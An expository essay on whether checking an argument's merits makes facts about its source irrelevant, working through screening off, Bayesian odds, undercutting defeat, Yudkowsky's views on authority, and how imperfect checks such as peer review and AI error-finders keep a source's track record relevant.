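# Whether judging an argument on its merits makes its origins irrelevant

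## What it means for one piece of evidence to make another irrelevant

Critics of the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity often attack it by criticising the people who put it forward. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the outlook behind much of the pursuit of human-level AI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, as Gebru's research institute, DAIR, explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that this kind of critique doesn't help anyone work out how likely advanced AI is or how dangerous it would be. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also asks readers to judge the argument on its merits, although it was written by a sceptic of the danger.

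Does it still matter where a piece of work came from once someone has checked it? This question isn't specific to AI. A patient reads a drug trial and then learns that the manufacturer paid for it. A mathematician receives a ten-page proof from a stranger whose last three proofs were wrong. Both can check the work, and both also know something about its source.

The *origin* of an argument covers who produced it, how, and with what motive. Its *merits* are the truth of its premises and the strength of its steps, whoever offers it. A *sound* argument has true premises and steps that all hold. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Treating origin as modest evidence, to be weighed with other evidence, is much less clearly a mistake.

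Philosophers also distinguish evidence about the world from evidence about how well someone has assessed that evidence. In the standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and they do support this conclusion. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, an oxygen shortage that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this height get such calculations right only half the time. The gauges and maps are her *first-order evidence*, since they bear directly on the fuel. The altitude is *higher-order evidence*. It has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank, but it seems to give her reason to doubt her conclusion. Facts about the origin of an argument are usually higher-order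 evidence too, about the author's reasoning or, if the author also taught the reader, about the reader's own.

### Updating by odds

To say exactly when one fact makes another irrelevant, we need a rule for how evidence changes belief. The usual one is Bayes' theorem, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. On learning evidence E:

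new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true. The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how far the hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds of sickness start at 1:4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore moves the odds to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick. The 90% rate is not enough by itself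 to make a positive result evidence of sickness, because if 90% of healthy patients also tested positive, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

Likewise, a geologist's testimony about rocks is good evidence to the extent that she would be less likely to give it if it were false.

Now suppose a second positive result arrives. If a different laboratory ran a fresh test with the same error rates, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the first laboratory's, we multiply by 3 again and reach 9:4, or 69%. If the second sheet of paper turns out to be a photocopy of the first, we multiply by 1. So the ratio for a later piece of evidence has to take account of what we already know:

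P(second | H, first) / P(second | not-H, first)

For the photocopy, both numbers are 1. This is why we can't work out how strong two pieces of evidence are together from their separate strengths. Another essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Argument Screens Off Authority* on Read the Sequences, gives an everyday example. If the sprinkler is running, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance is 9%, because the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night. If it is night and the sprinkler is running, the chance is 90%, the same as for the sprinkler alone.

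### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's term for what the sprinkler does to the night is *screening off*. He introduced it in *The Direction of Time* (1956) while trying to connect causes with correlations. One of his examples was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers to the example. The food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on the others. On a random night, the leading man has a 17% chance of being ill. If we hear that the leading lady is ill, his chance rises to about 43%. But if we already know that the food was tainted, his chance is 80% whether she is ill or not, so the food screens off her illness from his.

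Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, states the general definition. C screens off B from A when two conditions hold:

1. Pr(A | B) > Pr(A)
2. Pr(A | B ∧ C) = Pr(A | C)

C screens off B from A when B on its own raises the probability of A, but learning B changes nothing once we know C. The first condition is easy to overlook, but without it the price of tea would count as screened off from the leading man's health, even though it was never evidence about his health. So anyone who says that an argument's merits screen off its origin concedes that the origin is evidence until the merits are known.

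Weatherson illustrates this with a detective story. Let A be that the suspect is guilty, B that her fingerprints were at the scene, and C that she was at the scene when the crime took place. The prints are evidence of guilt only because they are evidence that she was there. If camera footage shows her in the room at the time of the crime, finding her prints does not strengthen the case against her, and not finding them would not weaken it.

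The example is tidy because it leaves out complications. Prints on the handle of the murder weapon would still count against the suspect after the footage came in, since they bear on what she did there as well as on whether she was there. Weatherson makes the definition relative to background evidence, which can also change the verdict. If the detective knows that the culprit wore gloves, a fresh set of bare prints may even count in her favour. So before agreeing that C has made B irrelevant to A, we have to check whether B bears on A in any other way.

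Sometimes we have to check the facts to find out whether one piece of evidence makes another irrelevant. In the 2008 US presidential election, a voter in Massachusetts was much more likely to back Barack Obama than a voter in Alabama. But in the polls Weatherson cites, voters who favoured abortion rights backed Obama at roughly the same rate in both states, a little under two to one. So once we know that a voter from one of these states favours abortion rights, learning which state they live in doesn't help us predict how they voted. We couldn't have worked that out from the definitions, and I see no reason to expect arguments and their sources to be different.

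### Chains and colliders

Arrows from causes to effects make it easier to see when screening off will happen. Roll two dice and add them up, with a prize for any total of ten or more. The first die affects the prize only through the total, which gives a *chain*:

first die → total → prize

If a prize is won when two dice total ten or more, a six on the first die raises the chance of winning from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2. But for someone who already knows that the total is ten, learning the first die's result gives no more information about the prize. The first die affects the prize only through the total, and in a chain like this, the middle screens off one end from the other.

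The two dice and their total form a different shape, a *collider*, in which two arrows run into the same place:

first die → total ← second die

In a collider, by contrast, learning the middle variable makes two independent ends dependent. If you roll two dice, you can't infer anything about the second from a six on the first. But if you also learn that the total is seven, the second must be a one.

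So the same fact, the total, makes the first die irrelevant to the prize and relevant to the second die. An argument can play either role. In Yudkowsky's essay on authority, the truth of a claim gives rise to good arguments, and good arguments convince the experts. If so, a reader who has the argument can ignore the experts. But a persuasive argument may also exist because somebody badly wanted one. Truth and motive then both help produce the argument, as the two dice produce the total, and learning that the motive was strong can lower the probability of the claim even though motive and truth were unrelated beforehand.

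### Undercutting and rebutting

Evidence can lose its force by being discredited as well as by becoming redundant. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, follows the philosopher John Pollock in distinguishing two ways evidence can be discredited. Suppose BuzzFeed reports that an official persuaded a witness to lie under oath. If *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* then independently report that the official did no such thing, their reports are *rebutting* evidence because they support the opposite conclusion. If it emerges instead that BuzzFeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal stake in the story, that is *undercutting* evidence because it weakens the link between the report and the official's guilt without giving any reason to think the official innocent.

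Undercutting evidence moves the report's likelihood ratio back towards 1. A reader who discounts the report entirely returns to the odds they held before reading it. Rebutting evidence can push the odds below those.

Facts about an argument's origin mostly undercut the argument rather than rebut its conclusion. If a movement with an ugly history produced an argument that AI is dangerous, the history may be a reason to give the argument less weight, but it is hardly a reason to think that AI is safe. The genetic fallacy often amounts to mistaking an undercutter for a rebutter. Sources that are reliably wrong are an exception, though a rare one. If a navigator picks the wrong road more often than not, their confident "left" is evidence for turning right.

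The detective's case shows how undercutting differs from screening off. Camera footage screens off the fingerprints by making them redundant, but the case against the suspect is no weaker, because the footage provides all the support that the prints did. Learning that the laboratory mixed up its samples undercuts the prints, which does weaken the case. With arguments, checking the merits might make the origin redundant, or the origin might undercut the check.

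Aisha's altitude doesn't fit comfortably into either of Pollock's categories. Someone who learns that a red light is shining on a red-looking wall can still say that the wall's appearance was a reasonable ground for believing it was red, and that they responded to it sensibly. Aisha can't say either of these things about her gauges, because if she takes the hypoxia seriously, she has to wonder whether they ever supported her conclusion. McGrath treats this as a third kind of defeat, higher-order defeat, in which a person has a reason to think that their belief rests on an unreliable basis.

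### Reasoners who cannot see every consequence

Standard probability theory cannot represent Aisha's predicament, at least where her evidence logically guarantees her conclusion. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, so a reasoner who follows the rules must be certain of every logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists this requirement, called *logical omniscience*, among the main complaints that the theory is too demanding for human beings. The requirement also means that a reasoner must be at least as confident in anything that follows from a claim as in the claim itself, however long the derivation.

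Nobody lives up to this. A sensible person would say there is a fifty-fifty chance that the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros). LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* uses this example to show that the uncertainty is entirely about what follows from what, since mathematics has already fixed the answer. Einstein had the same sort of ignorance in 1915. Astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's theory did not predict. Einstein worked out that general relativity did predict it, and he became more confident in his theory without any new observations. It is hard to explain why he was right to become more confident under the standard rule, which changes beliefs only in response to new evidence.

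A *bounded reasoner* has limited time, knowledge and skill, and cannot see at once everything that follows from the evidence. Only a bounded reasoner has much use for arguments. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the premises of a proof would already know its conclusion, and would never accept a bad step.

Philosophers have tried to loosen the theory to fit such people, but Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, find the best-known attempts inadequate. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed counting as possible anything the reasoner does not know to be false. This allows for ordinary ignorance, but it also excuses any contradiction the reasoner has failed to notice, however glaring. In 1983 Daniel Garber limited the reasoner to the sentences that matter for the problem at hand and allowed doubt about whether one entails another. But even a few sentences combine into logical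 truths too complicated for anyone to recognise. Jaakko Hintikka added "impossible worlds", situations that look possible but are not. Depending on how orderly those worlds have to be, his approach either excuses glaring contradictions or requires people to recognise logical truths that are too complicated for them. Skipper and Bjerring instead model which inferences a person can draw with the resources they have.

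A rougher approach to the question of origins is to treat a reader's check of an argument like the medical test: it can come back clean even when the argument is flawed. "Judged on its merits" could then mean either that the argument is sound or that a reader has checked it and found no flaw. If C is the proposition that a deductive argument is sound, and A is its conclusion, then Pr(A | C) is 1 and no fact about the author can change it, so C screens off the origin. But a reader learns only that they looked for a flaw and didn't find one, and whether that screens off the origin depends on how well they looked.

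There are five main positions on this gap. On the view closest to Yudkowsky's, a reader who has fully understood and checked an argument has almost nothing left to learn from its source. Others accept the probability theory but reply that real checks miss flaws, so a source's bad record should still lower the reader's confidence after a check that finds none. Others think the history of a belief can be a fair reason to doubt it, particularly if people would have come to hold it whether or not it was true. Some philosophers go further and say that evidence of a person's own unreliability should lower their confidence even in conclusions they have derived correctly, though Weatherson and others disagree. And some hold that a person may reasonably set aside an argument they cannot fault if they know they would find plenty of bad arguments just as convincing.

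## The view that a fully checked argument leaves nothing to learn from its source

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 essay that now appears on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks, neither supported by reasons. Arthur thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes, is 10% likely. Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics from people whose credentials he doesn't know. David supports his claim with a detailed explanation and references, and Arthur gives it 90%. Ernie's explanation involves several leaps of faith, so Arthur gives his claim 10%. David and Ernie each say their explanation is the best they could give to anyone.

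Authority and argument stop looking like interchangeable kinds of evidence once each pair supplies what was missing. Barry and Charles write out full technical cases that are equally good, and Arthur checks the references and finds nothing wrong. David and Ernie produce their credentials, which are about the same. Yudkowsky thinks that Arthur should still find David's claim much more plausible than Ernie's, but Barry's at most slightly more plausible than Charles's. The arguments are still worth hearing after one learns what the authorities think, but someone who knows the arguments fully has "very little left to learn from authority". This assumes that Arthur can follow the technical material. If he can't, he has to judge Barry's case by who is making it.

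Yudkowsky uses a sprinkler example to explain why authority and argument combine so differently, even though each moved Arthur to the same 90% or 10%. In the example, night affects whether the sprinkler is on, which in turn affects whether the pavement is slippery. Once we know that the sprinkler is on, the time of day adds no information about the pavement, so averaging the 90% based on the sprinkler with the 9% based on the night would give a badly wrong estimate.

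### From the graph to the equation

Yudkowsky draws the case of argument and authority as a chain of the same shape:

truth → argument goodness → expert belief

The argument is in the middle, so it screens off the expert's belief from the truth, which gives his equation:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

He reads this straight off the graph, but it also follows from the rule for updating odds. If we already know how good the argument is, learning that an expert believes the claim multiplies the odds by

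P(expert believes | claim true, argument) / P(expert believes | claim false, argument)

If experts respond only to the argument, then an argument of a given quality will convince them equally often whether its conclusion is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so learning that an argument of that quality convinced them does not change the odds that its conclusion is true.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose that half the claims in some field are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones have a good argument for them. Suppose also that experts accept 90% of the claims that have a good argument and 10% of those that don't.

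| What Arthur knows | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| An expert accepts the claim | 74% |
| The argument is good | 80% |
| The argument is good and an expert accepts the claim | 80% |
| The argument is bad and an expert accepts the claim | 20% |

If Arthur starts with the expert's opinion, the argument can still move his confidence in the claim up to 80% or down to 20%, but if he starts with the argument, the expert's opinion doesn't change his confidence. The last row is the hardest to accept. If Arthur really knows that the argument is bad, the expert's support doesn't make the claim more likely, because this must be one of the times when experts accept a claim without a good argument.

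Yudkowsky's sequel, *Hug the Query*, extends the comparison of authority and argument to direct observation. Lord Kelvin was a greater authority on physics than the Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics. But if you can follow the brothers' calculations, Kelvin's authority matters much less, and if you watch the plane fly, you hardly need the calculations. Yudkowsky advises looking for evidence as close to the question as you can get.

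A reader asked whether Kelvin stops mattering at that point because of screening off, or only because the probability is so near 100%. Evidence that something else has screened off has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it makes no difference at any odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 makes little difference at odds of 9,999 to 1, where it raises the probability from 99.99% to about 99.997%, but at even odds it would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

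Another reader asked whether you should trust your eyes less if the Wright brothers were professional magicians. You should, at least a little, because magicians know how to fake a flight. Yudkowsky's chain leaves out this effect of their profession on what you see.

### What has to hold

The equation follows from the graph, so everything depends on whether the graph fits the case. It fits if four things are true:

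1. The truth of the claim affects the source's belief only through reasons that the source could put into words.
2. The source has put all of those reasons into the argument.
3. The reader's assessment of the argument matches its actual quality.
4. The source's decision to present this argument tells the reader nothing more about the claim.

A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* explained why this requirement is hard to meet. "Argument goodness" covers both the argument that convinced the expert and the one the expert gives the reader, and these always differ at least slightly. The reader's opinion of the argument they were given can differ from both.

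Mathematicians often fail to meet the first condition. As another commenter pointed out, they may be quite sure that a statement is true long before they can sketch a proof, and it seems rational to follow them because of their past contributions to the field. If a number theorist offers a sketch full of obvious gaps, a reader can assess it perfectly and still learn something from her confidence, which comes from years of experience with similar problems that she couldn't put in writing.

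The economist Robin Hanson raised an objection to the second in the same comments, writing that people rarely give full technical cases to an audience able to understand them, and that the arguments they do present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. For example, an engineer might say that a bridge is safe and hand over a two-page calculation, leaving out that she has also walked the bridge and read forty years of inspection reports, because the calculation seems to be enough. Her belief then carries information that her argument doesn't. Yudkowsky removes this gap by stipulating that Ernie's explanation is the best he can give to anybody and includes every step he took and any authorities he relied on, which real authors hardly ever promise.

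For the third condition, a commenter described a mathematically inclined school student who goes through a proof line by line and finds nothing wrong. A mathematician glances at it and says it is invalid. The student's failure to find an error is no reason to ignore the mathematician. How much the source should still count after a fallible check can be calculated, and the next of the five positions is based on that calculation.

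The fourth fails when somebody has picked the evidence. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a clever arguer hired by the owner of box B, who outbid the owner of box A. The arguer writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out those that favour A. Each sign on the page may be real, and a reader could check them all. Learning that B's owner paid for the page still matters, because the reader then knows that signs are missing and that they would favour A.

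### What Yudkowsky concedes

The essay's title is stronger than its conclusion. Yudkowsky says that in practice nobody can completely eliminate reliance on authority, because good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a reader can't remove that advantage by hearing the evidence they did consider. He adds that very few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and that judging how strong a step is may take intuitions the reader couldn't acquire without the same thirty years of experience as the authority.

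Yudkowsky's example is the physicist E. T. Jaynes, an authority on Bayesian probability. He thinks it is legitimate to give a statement about the subject slightly more credence if it comes from Jaynes than if it comes from himself, since Jaynes's fifty more years of experience should count for something. But he adds that stronger arguments can easily overwhelm this advantage, and that he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

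The advantage may not always be slight. Suppose that one in five of the arguments that look sound to Arthur conflicts with a published result he has never heard of. Charles hasn't heard of these results either, so an argument from him has a 20% chance of being bad. Barry knows of the conflicting result nine times in ten, and when he does, he drops the argument. Out of 100 arguments he might have made, he keeps the 80 good ones and 2 of the 20 bad ones, so an argument he does make has only about a 2% chance of being bad. Even after Arthur has checked every line and every reference from both speakers, knowing that an argument came from Barry still helps him a lot in judging whether it is bad. Calling the advantage slight is about right for an algebraic slip in a textbook, because a valid derivation in elementary algebra leaves no counterevidence to miss, but it could be quite wrong for a claim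 about rocks.

Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's objection too, but defended his view as a good habit. In his reply under the essay, he wrote that people who can partly evaluate the arguments tend to give too much credence to authority, that even experts follow the herd, and that errors in mathematics go undetected. He concluded that it is generally wiser to try to rely more on argument wherever possible. He made an exception for global warming, where so many different observations matter that someone who tries to check the evidence personally will be "even more doomed" than someone who tries to decide which authority to trust.

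Other commenters doubted that people err mainly in the direction he described. One couldn't see an overall bias either way. Another thought people cite authority or argument depending on which supports them. A third, writing in 2024, thought a large part of the public now trusts experts too little, partly because popular cranks debate better than experts and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical points. Nobody in the exchange produced data, and the probability theory doesn't address which error is more common.

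### Which way the arrows point

One commenter accused Yudkowsky of assuming his conclusion. The commenter wrote that rearranging some words would make an equally plausible case that authority screens off argument, and asked why the arrow should run from argument to expert and not the other way. According to the commenter, medieval scholastics held that nothing counts as evidence until an authority has approved it.

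Turning both arrows round would not be enough to reverse the result. In a chain that runs from expert belief to argument to truth, the argument is still in the middle, and it still screens off the expert. The objection needs a graph with the expert's belief in the middle:

truth → expert belief → argument goodness

Here the expert somehow detects the truth and then writes an argument for what they already believe. Once we know what the expert believes, the quality of the argument is evidence only of how well they write arguments.

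A reader of *Hug the Query* asked Yudkowsky where his claims about the causes of expert opinion came from. He called them obvious first approximations, especially to how things ought to work. In their defense, he argued that giving a physical theory's supporters more authority wouldn't make the theory truer or the case for it stronger. A good expert may lead us to see the argument as stronger, but we are then inferring a cause from its effect, just as slippery pavement may lead us to think it is raining without making it rain.

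He also offered a fuller graph, with two more influences on what experts believe:

truth → argument → expert belief ← noise, bias

Noise and bias make experts less reliable guides for someone who can't follow the arguments, but they don't change the equation, because in this graph neither affects the argument or the truth.

The imagined intervention counts against the scholastic version, in which approval by an authority creates the evidence, but it doesn't rule out the graph with the expert's belief in the middle. Promoting the expert wouldn't change the truth in that graph either. Yudkowsky's arrow is right if "argument" means all the evidence and reasoning for a claim, since experts don't strengthen that case by believing it. The arrow can be wrong if "argument" means the pages in Arthur's hand, since experts often write those after making up their minds. A professional clarinettist may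 hear at once that one piece is better than another and only afterwards look for reasons. The verdict could well be better evidence than the reasons, and a listener who found the reasons weak would be foolish to ignore it.

So the commenter was right that the direction of the arrows is an assumption. It is a good assumption when the expert worked through a derivation before believing the result, but a poor one when the expert made the judgment before working out the argument.

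### The view as advice

Yudkowsky later drew a rule of debate from the same outlook. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, as quoted in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on Epistemic Conduct for Author Criticism*, he says people should first discuss an idea "as though it had descended from the heavens on a USB stick", and only then speculate about why anyone believes it. Bayes' theorem can't justify that order, since it gives the same answer whichever piece of evidence comes first. Another commenter made a better case for the rule: if more people read the beginning of a piece than the end, an opening attack on the author will reach many who never see the arguments meant to support it. Others replied that stating a conclusion before defending it is ordinary clear writing.

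Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long argued against deferring to experts by default, restates the position in *Against Modesty's Bailey*. He thinks that a smart, informed person's sincere belief can stop being evidence once you have thought enough about the claim and why that person believes it. Considering why they believe it adds something to Yudkowsky's equation, because it includes the grounds they left out and the pressures on them. Mowshowitz also says that people usually can't give a claim enough attention and understanding to get this far, and that deference is a method for those cases.

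Mowshowitz discusses an incident that Yudkowsky recalls from some years ago. Leopold Aschenbrenner asked Yudkowsky why he wasn't shifting his forecast at all towards those of smart people who expected human-level AI later, around 2050. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider them his *epistemic peers*. Mowshowitz explains the term as meaning people whose opinion, given the same information, you should weigh equally with your own until you hear their reasoning. Yudkowsky later said that he had already taken their arguments into account and that they hadn't understood his.

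Many forecasters, Aschenbrenner among them, have since moved to much earlier dates, and Mowshowitz counts this in Yudkowsky's favour. But this is a single case, recalled by the man who turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence about how often people do well by overruling experts. Yudkowsky himself says that not everyone can do it, because it takes "shmeerp", a word he coined for a combination of knowledge and an accurate sense of how far to trust one's own judgment over other people's.

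## The view that sources still count because checks miss flaws

People who hold the second position accept Yudkowsky's equation but point out that readers rarely have the knowledge it requires. The student who finds no flaw in a proof knows only that it passed his check, which is an imperfect sign of its quality.

The chain looks like this:

source → soundness of the argument → result of the check

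A reader would have to see the middle of the chain to screen off the source, but they see only the end. The dice from earlier show why this matters. If we know only that someone won the prize for a total of ten or more, the chance that they rolled a twelve is 1 in 6. If we then learn that the first die was a six, the chance rises to 1 in 3.

### What a clean check is worth

Suppose a careful author's arguments are sound 90% of the time and a careless author's 20% of the time. A mathematician could arrive at the second figure for a correspondent whose last three proofs were all wrong. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 20%.

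Suppose a reader checks 100 arguments from a careful author, 10 of them flawed, and 100 from a careless author, 80 of them flawed, and catches half of the flawed ones from each. Of the careful author's arguments, 95 pass and 90 of those are sound (about 95%). Of the careless author's, 60 pass and only 20 of those are sound (about 33%). So when the reader has gone through every line of an argument and found nothing wrong, they should be fairly sure of it if it came from the careful author and doubtful if it came from the careless one.

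In general, let f be the source's *flaw rate*, the share of its arguments that contain an error, and let d be the reader's *detection rate*, the probability that a check finds a flaw that is there. If sound arguments always pass, then:

P(sound | passed) = (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + f(1 − d)]

The top line counts the sound arguments, and the bottom line adds the flawed ones that slip through.

| Detection rate | Careful author (90% sound) | Careless author (20% sound) |
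|---|---|---|
| 0 (no check) | 90% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 33% |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The same result is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 1 / (1 − d), which is 2 for a reader who catches half of all flaws and 100 for one who catches 99%. The careful author's odds start at 9 to 1 and the careless author's at 1 to 4, a ratio of 36. A pass multiplies both by the same number, so the ratio is still 36 after any check that isn't perfect. In this model, then, an imperfect check never makes the source irrelevant. A good check does make the source matter less in practice, because it pushes both probabilities so close to 100% that they differ little.

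The model has two important simplifications. One is that the reader is equally good at catching both authors' mistakes. A careful author has probably removed the obvious ones already, so the remaining flaws may be harder to find. If the reader catches 30% of the careful author's flaws and 90% of the careless author's, the figures after a pass are 93% and 71%, much closer together than 95% and 33%.

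The other assumption is that sound arguments always pass. Suppose the reader wrongly rejects one sound argument in five and still catches half of the flawed ones. A pass now multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, slightly less than before. A failed check is no longer conclusive, since it multiplies the odds by 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. If the reader thinks they have found a mistake, the argument is still 78% likely to be sound if it came from the careful author, and 9% likely if it came from the careless one.

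So the source can matter after an argument fails a check as well as after it passes one. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, replied that many of these were the AI's errors and that experts could spot them quickly. The first item on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who looked at the item for Durrett, thought the claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. Torrey examined only a few items, so we can't estimate the rate of false alarms from his verdicts. But they show why someone who seems to have caught an expert in a mistake should look again.

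### How good real checks are

Hardly anyone knows their own detection rate, but researchers have measured other people's by planting errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major errors added. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine, or 29%, and short training courses barely helped. At that detection rate, passing a check would raise the chance that our two authors' arguments are sound only slightly, from 90% to 93% for one and from 20% to 26% for the other.

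The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two similar trials. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two out of eight planted weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the other, 68% of 203 reviewers didn't notice that a paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

These figures may understate what a determined reader can do, because a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to list its remaining faults. But in the BMJ trial, the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did. They are the relevant group here, because the papers passed their checks. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers found most often.

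A clean report from reviewers also doesn't mean that few errors are left. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an error checker built on the language model GPT-5 over 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at three leading AI venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of the papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers understood the results. Human experts checked 316 of the flags and confirmed 263. The checker found 60% of the errors that the researchers planted to test it.

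Published mathematics has errors too. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and he checked and confirmed all five. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, in a calculation he had wondered about for some time.

AI checkers have since become much better than human reviewers at finding planted errors. In a preprint, a team led by Ruslan Rust tested 15 language models on the BMJ papers from 2008. The models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for the human reviewers, according to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a similar test for economics papers that evaluate policies. In July 2026 one model found 99% of the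 errors, while the best models eighteen months earlier had found about 30%.

A reader with a tool like that is close to the situation in the third row of the table, where even the careless author's arguments are 96% likely to be sound if they pass the check. But the 99% figure applies to papers with a single error, and detection gets worse when a paper contains several. It also covers only the kinds of error on the researchers' list, which they don't claim is complete, so a clean result is much weaker evidence against mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

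### Arguments with many steps

So far the flaw rate has applied to whole arguments. Many arguments, including the one that AI could end humanity, depend on several steps all being right, and small risks of a flaw at each step add up.

If a source gets 1% of steps wrong, a 20-step argument from it has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of being sound. If the source gets 5% wrong, the chance is 0.95^20, or 36%. When a reader with a 50% chance of catching each error checks every step and finds none, the probability that any given step holds rises from 99% to about 99.5% for the better source and from 95% to about 97.4% for the worse one. The chance that all 20 steps hold is then 90% for the better source and 59% for the worse.

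| Flaw rate per step | Sound before checking | Sound after a pass at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% | 59% |

A difference of four percentage points per step is hard for a reader to notice in any one step, but it grows to 31 points in the conclusion even after a check. In *Rational Self-Doubt and the Failure of Closure*, Schechter uses an extremely long deduction to challenge the principle that we are justified in believing whatever we competently deduce from a justified belief. Someone who has carried out thousands of steps, each competently as far as they can tell, has good reason to suspect a mistake somewhere.

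Multiplying the steps' probabilities assumes that a flaw in one step makes a flaw in another neither more nor less likely. But mistakes often come in groups. If an author misreads a definition that every step uses, all 20 steps are wrong. A source whose 5% flaw rate came entirely from such misreadings would produce sound chains 95% of the time, not 36%. At the other extreme, if no two flaws ever occurred in the same argument, the 20 risks of 5% would add up to 100% and no chain would be sound. A 5% flaw rate per step is therefore consistent with any rate of sound chains from 0% to 95%.

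The check involves the same assumption, because the 59% figure relies on the reader having a separate chance to catch each flaw. This makes a bad chain more likely to be caught, since it often contains more than one flaw. Suppose instead that half of readers understand the subject and catch everything, while the other half catch nothing. A pass from a reader of unknown type then leaves the chain only 53% likely to be sound. Human reviewers do seem to differ in this way. If each of the 221 reviewers had caught each of the eight weaknesses with an independent probability of 25%, about 10% of them would have found none, but 16% found none.

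If a second reader with a detection rate of 0.5 also finds no flaw, the odds that the argument is sound double again, provided the two readers' misses are unrelated, but the second check adds nothing if both readers miss the same flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose shared errors made their votes worth about two independent ones.

### When the conclusion is a very small probability

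An undetected flaw matters most when an argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that examines a possible catastrophe and puts its probability at one in a billion. The report's authors worked out that number on the assumption that their argument was sound. A reader who wants the probability of the catastrophe itself needs a longer sum:

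P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(¬A) × P(X | ¬A)

Here X is the catastrophe, A is the proposition that the argument is sound, and ¬A is the proposition that it isn't. The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose the argument looks very solid, so the reader puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, and that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if there were a flaw, again one in a thousand. Then the first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. The second term remains even if the report calls the catastrophe impossible.

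The report's origin matters because it affects P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed. If its authors' record suggests a one in ten chance of a flaw, the same report implies a risk of one in ten thousand. Checking helps, but if 1% of such reports are flawed, a reader would have to catch 99.99% of the flaws to bring the second term down to one in a billion.

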